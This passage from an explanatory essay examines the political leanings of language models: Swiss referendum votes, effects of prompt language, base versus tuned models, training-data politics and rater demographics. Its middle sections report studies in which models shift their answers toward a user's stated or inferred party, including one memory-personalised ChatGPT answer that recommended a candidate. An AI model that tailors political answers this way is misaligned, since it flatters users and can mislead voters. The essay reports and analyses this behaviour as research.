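GPT-5.4 sided with the Swiss public on 47 of 48 votes (97.9%). Grok matched the public least often, on 60.4% of votes. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative answer. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, respectively. Barmettler calls this an aversion to change, which a left-right score would not reveal. Based on the published figures, a model that always voted no would have matched the public on 26 of the 48 votes (54%), only slightly fewer than Grok.

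Barmettler's favoured explanation for the shift towards the centre is that models endorse progressive principles but reject specific bills that have drawbacks. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more bills will agree with them less. This fits Grok and Mistral, but the other six models don't look unusually cautious. They voted yes between 45% and 65% of the time, while the public approved 22 of the 48 proposals, or 46%. The contrast between abstract principles and concrete bills is also less clear than this explanation suggests, because the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each policy and the short referendum summaries did not.

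### Did the models remember the results?

The models may have read about these referenda during training, and the prompts gave each vote's title and date. Barmettler calls memory the most serious problem for the comparison with the public. To check for it, he compared referenda held before each model's release with those held afterward, which the model can't have seen in training. Command A matched the public on 80% of the earlier votes and 75% of the later ones, and Llama on 75% and 62.5%. Each model had only eight later votes, so one different answer would change that figure by 12.5 points. The paper doesn't give these figures for GPT-5.4, where the check matters most because its record is near-perfect.

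Barmettler argues that memory couldn't explain the shift towards the centre in any case, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party's advice a model follows. This seems wrong, because a model that voted according to remembered results would agree most with the parties that win most often, and in Switzerland those tend to be near the centre. Memory would also make a model vote the same way in every language, as GPT-5.4 nearly always did. The paper doesn't rule out memory as part of the explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Llama and Mistral often changed their votes with the language and several models matched the public on only about 70% of votes.

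The sample of eight models is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for the claim that a questionnaire cannot predict votes. All eight shifted the same way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if each were equally likely to shift in either direction. The correlation between a model's position on the questionnaire and the political direction of its votes was −0.25, but the true figure could be strongly negative or moderately positive. Barmettler describes the two as "decoupled", but eight models are too few to rule out a link.

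### Changing the language

Each official booklet comes in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so Barmettler could put the same proposal to a model four times. GPT-5.4 and Claude hardly changed their votes between languages. Llama voted yes on 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian. Mistral went from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower the 82% to about 48%. Grok was 83% consistent across languages, but it nearly always voted no, which makes matching votes likely even if language affects its answers.

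French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss cantons often vote differently, but the gaps between a model's French and German votes showed no significant relation to the gaps between the cantons. With 48 votes, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest relation. The pattern would probably be clearer if the models were reproducing the politics of each language's speakers.

Debevc and colleagues reached a similar view after testing models in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scales, but it rarely changed the order of the political roles they asked models to play. The pattern was the same for widely used languages and less common ones such as Slovenian. Shifts this small can still reverse a yes-or-no answer when a model is close to undecided, which may partly explain why the Swiss votes look so unstable.

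Language also affects whether a user gets an answer. Gemini refused 98% of the short questions in German and 54% of those in Romansh. When the prompt included the full booklet, it refused only 13% of the German questions. Barmettler cites earlier work by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's Bard refused 90% of Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin and 19% of English ones.

### When the asker names a party

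A model is sycophantic when it adjusts its answer to what the user seems to want. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether sycophancy affects political scores by changing one sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

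The questions came from the Political Compass Test and two Pew Research Center sources: a 25-question political quiz and 1,540 survey items with known answers from Democrats and Republicans. For each survey item, the researchers measured the distance between the model's single answer and each party's answers as the average number of steps along the answer options, divided by the largest possible number of steps. They then counted the items on which the model was closer to Democrats.

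The next table covers the 500 survey items that divide the parties most. Its last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan items, in which the models first had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Stated asker | Items closer to Democrats, range over six models | Model names the Democratic answer as the one wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
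| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was a conservative Republican, the share of items on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most items. On the Political Compass Test, all the models except GPT-4o crossed to the right of centre. Measured by average distance, the models moved eight times as far towards Republicans for the Republican asker as they did towards Democrats for the Democratic asker.

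Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model infers who is asking even when the prompt doesn't say. Asked to describe the person behind an unlabelled question, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure 94% of the time, usually because of the multiple-choice format. If they also assume that such a person wants liberal answers, labelling the asker as progressive gives them little new information, while labelling the asker as conservative changes a great deal.

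### A guess about the asker, or a lean of the model's own?

A ceiling effect could produce much of the same asymmetry. A model that is closer to Democrats on about 73% of items can gain at most 27 points, and the progressive label added 16 of them. On the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, that rise from 73% to 89% is a shift of about 1.1. The conservative label's drops from 73% to 43% and to 14% are shifts of about 1.3 and 2.8. The conservative label still has the larger effect on this scale, but only by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6.

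The distance measure also has a lower limit, because Democrats disagree among themselves and no single answer can match them all. A model that already gives their most typical answer can't get closer. The eightfold ratio compares average shifts of 0.081 and 0.010, and it is unstable because the second is so small. Over four repeated runs, the average shift towards Democrats under the progressive label was roughly zero.

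Törnberg and Schimmel accept that their data fit a ceiling effect. Models that started further left moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80, and moved less for the progressive one. They reasonably take this as evidence against the idea that training makes models resist conservative cues. But the pattern doesn't show why the models start on the left, because if every model ended up in roughly the same place for a Republican, those that started further left would have moved further whatever the reason for their starting point. The correlation is also based on only six models.

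The remaining evidence is that when the asker is unidentified, models predict that the asker wants the Democratic answer 75% of the time, nearly as often as for a declared progressive. But the models gave this prediction and their own answer in the same reply. A model that leans left might treat the liberal answer as correct and predict that a researcher wants the correct answer. When the models rated the unidentified asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint of 4.

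A smaller experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence against the guessing explanation. It presented the 30 items as coming from an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a mailed survey. If the lean came from models assuming that a liberal academic was asking, their answers to the retiree should have moved well to the right. The average distance from Democrats rose by only 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5's answers moved more than the other models' did, by 0.14 for the ordinary American, so guessing may account for some of its lean.

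Some of the shift may also come from models following instructions. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is close to asking the model to answer as a conservative Republican would, and Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this probably contributes. They show convincingly that models adapt to users who state their partisanship. Their evidence that the usual left lean is itself an adaptation to the auditor is much weaker, and they don't claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt.

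### Personalised answers before an election

Most people don't state their party before asking a question, though a chatbot may have picked up hints from earlier conversations. Princeton researchers tested the effect of those hints in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last four days before the US midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each question four times through the user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

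The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which ones used memory. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations (about a tenth of a point) more than two answers without memory differed from each other.

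With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If answers to Democrats and Republicans moved equally in opposite directions, the gap between them grew by less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. The largest changes came on questions about news. The answers seem to differ in what they emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone.

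Answers in single conversations can change more than the averages show. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found such outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both personalised. A few days earlier, McQue (2026) had reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. The two accounts don't conflict, because the audit covers only ChatGPT.

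The effect is much smaller than Törnberg and Schimmel's, perhaps because ChatGPT in the audit had to infer users' politics, could write at length instead of picking an option, and was given many questions that asked for information more than opinion. The audit may also understate personalisation, because a model often has access to the user's name and rough location even with memory off. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its results preliminary.

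### Which findings hold up?

The most robust finding is that models lean left on American policy questions. The lean appears in all three of Törnberg and Schimmel's question sets and with every non-partisan asker tested. It is milder in free-form answers. In the LessWrong replication's most realistic condition, most of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left, but the judges placed only 10.5% firmly on the left.

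The distance from the centre is much less reliable, because wording, answer format and language all change it. Comparisons between models hold under some changes but not others. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing under 2%. But a model's position on the Swiss questionnaire did not predict its votes, and the models tested by Aldahoul and colleagues ranked differently on survey questions than on bills. The centrism on Swiss referenda is the least certain result, and would be more convincing if it appeared again on votes held after the models' training ended.

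### One compromise or many answers

A researcher who looks only at averages could mistake a model that adapts to each user for one that finds a compromise. For each of the five people from earlier, a fully sycophantic model would recommend the minimum wage that person already favours. Its average recommendation would be $12, the same as if it had recommended the mean to everyone.

Preference training can produce this outcome without any change to the voting rule. The Borda result assumes the reward model has no information about the raters' politics. If the prompt reveals the user's politics, and raters reward answers that suit the user, the reward model can learn a separate ranking for each kind of user. In the earlier example, with three raters at 1, two at 6 and answers at 1, 3 and 10, training on all the raters together favoured answer 3. With separate rankings, each group gets its favourite,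 answer 1 for the first and answer 3 for the second. The average distance between a person and the answer they get falls from 2.4 to 1.2.

Tailoring answers to users' inferred politics improves average satisfaction, and predictions about the median or the mean then apply only to users whose politics the model can't infer. But people no longer get the same answer to the same question. A Democrat and a Republican who get different answers may never learn that the other version exists, whereas they could at least argue about a single compromise answer that they both disliked.

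## At which stage of training does the political lean appear?

If combining raters' preferences pushes models to the left on American policy, the lean should be weak before preference optimisation and stronger after it. Researchers can check this when a developer releases the base model alongside the finished one, or publishes the versions in between. Some place base models near the political centre and tuned models on the left, but others find the lean already present in the base model and its training text.

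### Base models near the centre, tuned models on the left

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They presented each statement in its original form, reworded, and with the opposite political meaning. They asked for responses in ten ways and added two commercial models for comparison, collecting 88,110 answers in all.

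A separate classifier labelled the answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. A model's net agreement with one side's statements is the share it agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and its overall score is

(net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. The base models scored around zero, and the tuned versions scored clearly to the left in all three families. Even the furthest left scored only about −0.5.

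Aldahoul and colleagues found the same pattern with their survey of American policy questions. They gave the 2022 and 2024 questions to the base and tuned versions of three models, five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first. They then used each model's most common answer. The table shows how far each model moved left between its base and tuned versions.

| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 survey | Leftward shift, 2024 survey |
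|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

On the 2022 scale, the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican are about 7.3 points apart, so Qwen's shift is nearly half that distance. The tuned models all ended up at about −2.75, just to the right of the average strong Democrat. The base versions of Qwen and Falcon were close to the average voter, but Llama's was already at −1.73, more than halfway to its final position.

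Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it, and they connect this to human preference data and example answers. Their comparison is better evidence for when the lean appears than for what causes it. Post-training has several stages, and comparing a model before and after all of them can't show which stage shifted its lean.

They also report that tuning makes models more consistent. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned ones were as consistent as strong partisans. But their measure of consistency depends only on a model's average answer, so this is largely the same result as the shift in that average.

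### The same timing for attitudes to countries

Post-training can also change which countries a model favours. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of base and tuned models short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was an accident. Each model had to pick the country that acted more justifiably and, separately, the one that acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the order of the countries to cancel out any preference for the first one named. They based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios where most models gave opposite answers to the two questions, as a real preference would require.

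The preferences are in log-odds, where zero means that a model favours neither country. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from −0.15 as a base model to +2.91 after post-training, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Three of the four Chinese models (all but Yi, from 01.AI) moved towards China, and the three Western models moved against it.

Six matches out of seven could be due to chance. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. When it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its preference fell to +0.84, and it picked China almost exactly as often as the other country.

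Bladon and Bent say they can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF, or tell whether the shifts were deliberate policy or a side effect of training for something else, although their paper's title attributes the shifts to humans. The shifts could come from raters from the developer's own country or from example answers collected there. The result does show that post-training doesn't always move models in the same political direction. If models from different companies all move left on American policy, something in their training must favour that direction.

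### Left-leaning text at every stage

The political lean could come from the training text itself. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three models whose developers publish it. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the table, pre-training is the stage that produces the base model.

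| Data | Stage | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Left-leaning share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pre-training | 1.77 | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pre-training | 1.66 | 62% |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 2.27 | 69% |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 2.55 | 72% |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | SFT | 6.28 | 86% |
| OLMo 3 preference data | DPO | 4.46 | 82% |

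Most of the text isn't political. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents together make up about 5.4% of the pre-training data and 2.5% of the post-training data. The ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be somewhat too low, because in a test on news articles the classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' own positions with 239 statements from European voting guides, grouped into eight issues such as social welfare and migration. They varied the wording and the instructions and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. The base, fine-tuned and preference-optimised versions of OLMo 3 all took the same side on each issue, although the base model's stances were weaker and, on two issues, not statistically significant.

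The researchers also measured the balance of support and opposition on each issue in the training data. For OLMo 3, the correlation between this balance and the model's stances was 0.92 for the base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 after fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference optimisation. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, but the Pythia result was not statistically significant.

These results suggest that the lean could come from the text a model learns from. A base model learns from political text that is roughly two-thirds left-leaning, so it leans slightly left. It then learns to imitate example answers whose political content is 86% left-leaning, and moves further left. This would produce the timing that Aldahoul and colleagues found, even if no rater ever compared two political answers.

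### Why the correlation doesn't prove cause

A correlation of 0.9 between the models and their data is weak evidence of a close tie, because it would be high for almost any two sources that lean left. Ceron and colleagues worded some issues so that support is the left-wing position, such as an expanded welfare state, and others so that opposition is, such as a restrictive migration policy. A left-leaning source therefore scores above zero on the first kind and below zero on the second, so the scores of two such sources will correlate across the issues even if neither influenced the other.

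The correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. Suppose the training data scores +0.6 on every issue where support is left-wing and −0.6 on every other issue, while a model scores +0.1 and −0.1. The correlation is 1, although the model barely takes a side. If post-training then moved the model to +0.8 and −0.8, the correlation would still be 1. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because the lean's direction can be present from the start while its size grows a great deal during post-training.

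The correlation also can't show which text mattered, because the four pre-training datasets have almost the same pattern of stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If OLMo's base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 correlates at 0.96 with another dataset, the model must correlate at 0.77 or higher with that dataset, even if it was trained on none of it. Each correlation is also based on only eight issues, and the 95% interval for the base model and Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99.

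Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't show that changing the data would change the model. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports an experiment that tested this for later training. Researchers trained Phi 3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on either left-wing or right-wing policy positions. The right-wing training had a much stronger effect, because the models already leaned left. When the models wrote opinionated summaries instead of answering set questions, nearly all of them still leaned left, but the ones with right-wing training leaned left the least. Later data can therefore change a model's stances. The same test for pre-training would require rebuilding a base model from different text, which would cost far more.

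Not every study links a model's political positions to its post-training data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared an earlier OLMo model's positions on 32 Supreme Court cases with the stances in its fine-tuning and preference data and found no significant correlation with either. But the fine-tuning data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the cases, and the preference data for only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link.

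### Can researchers score a base model?

Comparisons between base and tuned models assume that the same questions measure political lean in both. But base models don't reliably answer questions, so a base model could score near zero because its answers contain little information.

Random answers make a model's political lean look smaller than it is. Suppose a model gives the liberal answer to 80% of two-choice questions when it isn't guessing, but it guesses on half of them. It gives the liberal answer to 40% of all questions by preference and to another 25% by chance, so its measured share is 65%. If post-training only stopped the guessing, the share would rise to 80%, and the gap between liberal and conservative answers would double from 30 to 60 percentage points. Researchers would record a large shift to the left even though the model's preferences had not changed.

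Faulborn and colleagues' results show this problem. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately to the left when asked for its opinion on each statement, but far to the right when asked to "please respond" to it. The direction of the tuned models' lean was more stable across the different requests. The researchers acknowledge that the base models gave worse answers and that these models' scores are much less certain. An average near zero is weak evidence of where such a model stands.

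The three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept were steadier. When the researchers reversed the answer options, the models' most common answers stayed the same for more than 85% of the questions, whereas guessing would give a match about half the time. Randomness alone therefore probably can't explain why Qwen and Falcon started near the centre, but a habit of agreeing could. A model that says "support" to nearly everything would score near the centre on a survey that mixes liberal and conservative proposals. Reversing the options exposes a model that always picks whichever comes first, as the base version of Mistral Nemo did, but not one that agrees in either order.

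A newer comparison suggests that base models are not always more erratic than tuned ones. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models posts by politicians from around the world and asked each model for its own stance, using five differently worded multiple-choice questions. The options included "neutral" and "not sure". Each cell of the table gives the base model's figure first, then the tuned model's.

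| Model | Agreement across wordings | Agreement without neutral and unsure answers | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9%, 61.7% | 70.1%, 73.9% | 0%, 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8%, 49.5% | 67.8%, 68.2% | 3.1%, 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.5%, 54.2% | 63.0%, 70.3% | 5.1%, 16.2% |

Two of the three models became less consistent after tuning, mainly because they sometimes switched between taking a side and staying neutral. When the researchers left out neutral and unsure answers, all three became at least slightly more consistent. These figures don't rule out a habit of agreeing, since a model that supported every post would be perfectly consistent.

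Post-training seems to make models more likely to give neutral answers when they can, and more likely to choose the liberal answer when they must pick a side. A survey that offers only "support" and "oppose" records only the second change.

### What base models write when nobody asks them to choose

Having a base model continue a text avoids some of these problems, because that is what it learned to do. Rozado measured base models in four ways. They scored near the centre on political orientation tests but leaned mildly left on the three measures based on longer text. They used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress slightly more than phrases typical of Republicans, made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, and wrote more positively about public figures on the left. Tuned models also leaned left on all three measures, generally more strongly.

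Rozado suggests that base models' incoherent answers add noise to the orientation tests and hide the lean. This explanation fits the arithmetic above and is evidence against the view that post-training creates the whole lean. He also warns that the incoherence may weaken the text-based measures, so base models could lean more than those measures show.

A base model can have a mild average lean and still write one-sided text. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, on subjects from abortion to cooking steak. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". After "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it wrote as if it were the conservative think tank. The tuned model called abortion "a complex and sensitive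 topic" and began listing arguments for and against, and it described Medicare for All as a proposal without judging it.

The base model here writes more like a mix of partisans than like a centrist. It imitates whichever kind of writer the opening suggests, and its progressive and conservative texts partly cancel out when averaged. Post-training replaces those voices with a single assistant that usually presents several perspectives. A shift in the average score from zero to slightly left of zero therefore doesn't capture the larger change, which is the loss of variety.

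Tam found a similar narrowing inside the model. She used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates Democrats from Republicans. The 84 openings spanned a range of 1.75 along this direction in the base model and 0.40 in the tuned one. Because she derived the direction from the tuned model, a base model's score along it can't be read as a partisan position, as she points out, so the narrowing is more informative than the positions.

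Tam also argues that the left lean in other studies may come from forced-choice questions, which rule out the balanced answer a tuned model would otherwise give. The question format probably explains part of the lean's size, but it can't explain all of it, because Rozado found the lean in policy recommendations and other open text, and the LessWrong replication of the Washington Post's test found a mild one in GPT-5.5's unrestricted answers. Tam tested only one small model from 2024, and others may hedge less.

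### Fine-tuning sets the stance early

Most of these comparisons can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimisation. Ceron and colleagues scored OLMo 3 after each stage, but they studied existing models and didn't vary the training data. Bhatia and colleagues varied the data by training models themselves, and they measured the models' stances during training. They fine-tuned each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families separately on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach political views.

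The political stances in the two datasets nevertheless differ. Of the examples related to the 11 test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca supported the topic in question. Models learned these stances quickly. On immigration, fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, an increase the model reached within the first 9% of that training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

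No raters had compared any answers at this stage, but a researcher who tested only the two finished models might conclude that one company's raters preferred caution and the other's favoured immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the dataset's answers and tended to avoid taking sides. Alpaca's support for immigration may not be a political preference either, because the dataset tends to support whatever topic comes up. The same tendency would look conservative on the death penalty, another of the 11 topics.

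### Preference optimisation makes neutral answers rarer

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with preference data from two public datasets. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, while HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic RLHF recipe, and with SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no reference model and trains only toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

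The next table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed during training on UltraFeedback, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

The researchers describe this as little or no drift. That is fair for many of the figures, but SimPO's 24-point shift on climate change is more than half the size of the largest shift they report from fine-tuning. Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine cases. They should have become more common if preference optimisation naturally selected the answer that nobody objects to.

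PPO and DPO moved the model away from neutral answers in different directions. On immigration, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 11 points and left opposition unchanged, while DPO raised opposition by 10 points and support by only 2. Both methods used the same dataset, so any political preference in its labels was too weak to determine which way the model moved.

### The gap between chosen and rejected answers

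Preference optimisation learns only from differences between the two answers in a pair. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding points for style to points for its political stance:

score = style + w × stance

Here w is the weight that training gives to politics. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so if both answers in a pair support a higher minimum wage equally strongly, their stance terms cancel and the pair gives no information about w. Even if the rater has strong views on wages, her choice can only show which explanation she found clearer.

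Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance between chosen and rejected answers the value gap. It was small in both public datasets: most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style, and the chosen answers supported, opposed or stayed neutral on a topic about as often as the rejected ones did. The counts by Ceron and colleagues are therefore limited evidence about the effect of OLMo 3's preference data. A dataset can contain more than four left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one and still not push a model left, if the rejected answers lean left as much as the chosen ones.

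To test the effect of a wide gap, Bhatia and colleagues built their own dataset. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other it was always the rejected one.

The results for Llama-3-3B on immigration depended on the method. PPO barely moved the model in either direction. DPO greatly strengthened its support for immigration when the chosen answers were supportive, but moved it only part of the way towards opposition when they opposed it. SimPO changed the model less than DPO did, raising support by 15 percentage points when the chosen answers were supportive. Preference optimisation can thus change a model's politics when the pairs differ politically, though it works best in the direction the fine-tuned model already favours.

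Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for straying from the reference model, and they found that a smaller penalty allowed more movement. The penalty is probably part of the reason, but they also ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as the one they used for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, so it may explain some of the difference between the methods.

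### Which effects could come from combining ratings?

The lean in base models can't come from combining ratings, because nobody has rated their answers. The same is true of the stances that Bhatia and colleagues' models learned directly from their fine-tuning examples. The method of combining ratings can matter only later, when raters choose between answers that differ politically, and raters in the public datasets seldom had that choice.

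Ratings can still influence fine-tuning indirectly. OpenAI had already used human preferences to train the ChatGPT models whose answers are collected in WildChat, so a new model that imitates those answers also copies some of what earlier raters rewarded. If those raters liked cautious answers, the new model will learn to be cautious before its own preference stage. Some developers also mix the stages. As Tam describes, Meta trained Llama 3.1 in several rounds of fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the best ones become examples to imitate. Ratings therefore affect which examples are used in fine-tuning, and anyone comparing the stages would attribute that influence to the examples.

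Either of these could explain the rise in neutral answers that Osman and colleagues found. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, neutrality came from the fine-tuning examples, and training on UltraFeedback reduced it. But a model produced that dataset's labels, so they contain no compromise between people who disagree about politics. Humans labeled HH-RLHF, and training on it hardly changed the stances on abortion. However, those raters rarely had to choose between political positions, so the dataset doesn't test the voting rule either.

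Bhatia and colleagues used public data and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Companies' private data might be different. If a developer deliberately collected comparisons between left-leaning, right-leaning and two-sided answers, the value gap would be wide, and its raters' politics would matter much more than they did in these experiments. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Josh Engels and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. That makes it more plausible that fine-tuning dominates in large commercial models too, although refusing dangerous requests is a different behaviour from taking sides on political questions such as the minimum wage.

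## Whose ratings are used, and how do they lean?

However ratings are used to train a model, the result depends on who the raters are. In the median voter theorem, the winning position is the median among the people who vote, and the median among paid raters can be very different from the public's.

### When a panel becomes 55% left-leaning

Suppose a third of the raters want an answer at −1 (left) on a political scale, a third at 0 (centre) and a third at +1 (right). The median and the mean are both 0. The company then recruits from somewhere else, and the panel becomes 55% left, 22.5% centre and 22.5% right. The median moves to −1, because more than half the raters now want an answer at −1, while the mean moves to about −0.33.

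The median would still be 0 with the left's share at 49%, but it jumps when that share passes 50%. Real camps are more spread out, which makes the jump smaller. If the left-leaning raters were spread evenly between −1.5 and −0.5, the median of the 55% panel would be about −0.59, near the moderate edge of their camp.

As the left's share of raters grows, Bradley-Terry training favours the centre answer up to a slightly higher share than a majority vote does. Suppose the available answers are at −1, 0 and +1, and centrist raters split evenly when comparing the two outer ones. On the panel that is 55% left, the centre answer still wins, with an average win rate of 61.3% compared with 60.6% for the left answer. The left answer overtakes it once the left's share reaches about 56%. Near that point the fitted scores are almost equal, so the reference model largely determines which answer users see.

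### Who the raters are

The best-documented commercial panel is still the one used for InstructGPT in 2022. Of its roughly 40 contractors, 19 answered a voluntary survey. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of the respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. The survey had no questions about politics, and an American left-right scale would have fit most of the respondents poorly.

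OpenAI also screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about how to rank answers and which texts were sensitive, a category that included political content. This could have favoured people who shared the researchers' politics. However, the screened labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and a second group hired without the test agreed on 77%, so the test didn't produce unusually like-minded raters. Political disagreements may have had little effect on either figure, since labellers marked only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinionated content.

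An earlier OpenAI panel was quite different. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 labellers and found that they were more likely to be White and American. Findings about one panel may therefore not apply to the same company's next panel.

Political scientists have generally found that Americans recruited through online marketplaces for small paid tasks, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, are younger and more liberal than the public. A company that hired its raters there would probably get a left-leaning panel. But the summarisation team hired and trained its own labellers instead of using Mechanical Turk, and the InstructGPT team recruited through a freelancing site and a data-labelling company.

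More is known about the raters behind public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers encouraged them to raise subjects on which people around them disagree. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 participants, reports that about 65% of the original group were White, half were under 35 and 7% were 65 or older.

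PRISM includes British and American samples that match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. These samples can still lean politically, because a 60-year-old who rates chatbots online may not vote like other 60-year-olds. The demographic questions that Kirk and colleagues describe cover religion, education and employment, but not party or ideology, so any political lean is hard to check. Community Alignment, a dataset Meta released in 2025, is much larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons from raters in five countries.

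Companies reveal far less about the raters for their current models. They don't normally publish the raters' party or ideology, the share of comparisons that other models judge, or how often raters disagree about political answers. Outsiders can't work out the raters' politics from pooled comparisons either. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that when groups of raters conflict, no amount of pooled data is enough to determine both how large each group is and what it prefers. If the left-leaning answer wins 55% of comparisons, the panel might be 55% firm left-wingers and 45% firm right-wingers, or everyone on it might slightly prefer that answer.

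### Where the claim about liberal, educated raters comes from

The idea that human feedback moves models towards the views of liberal, educated people goes back to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

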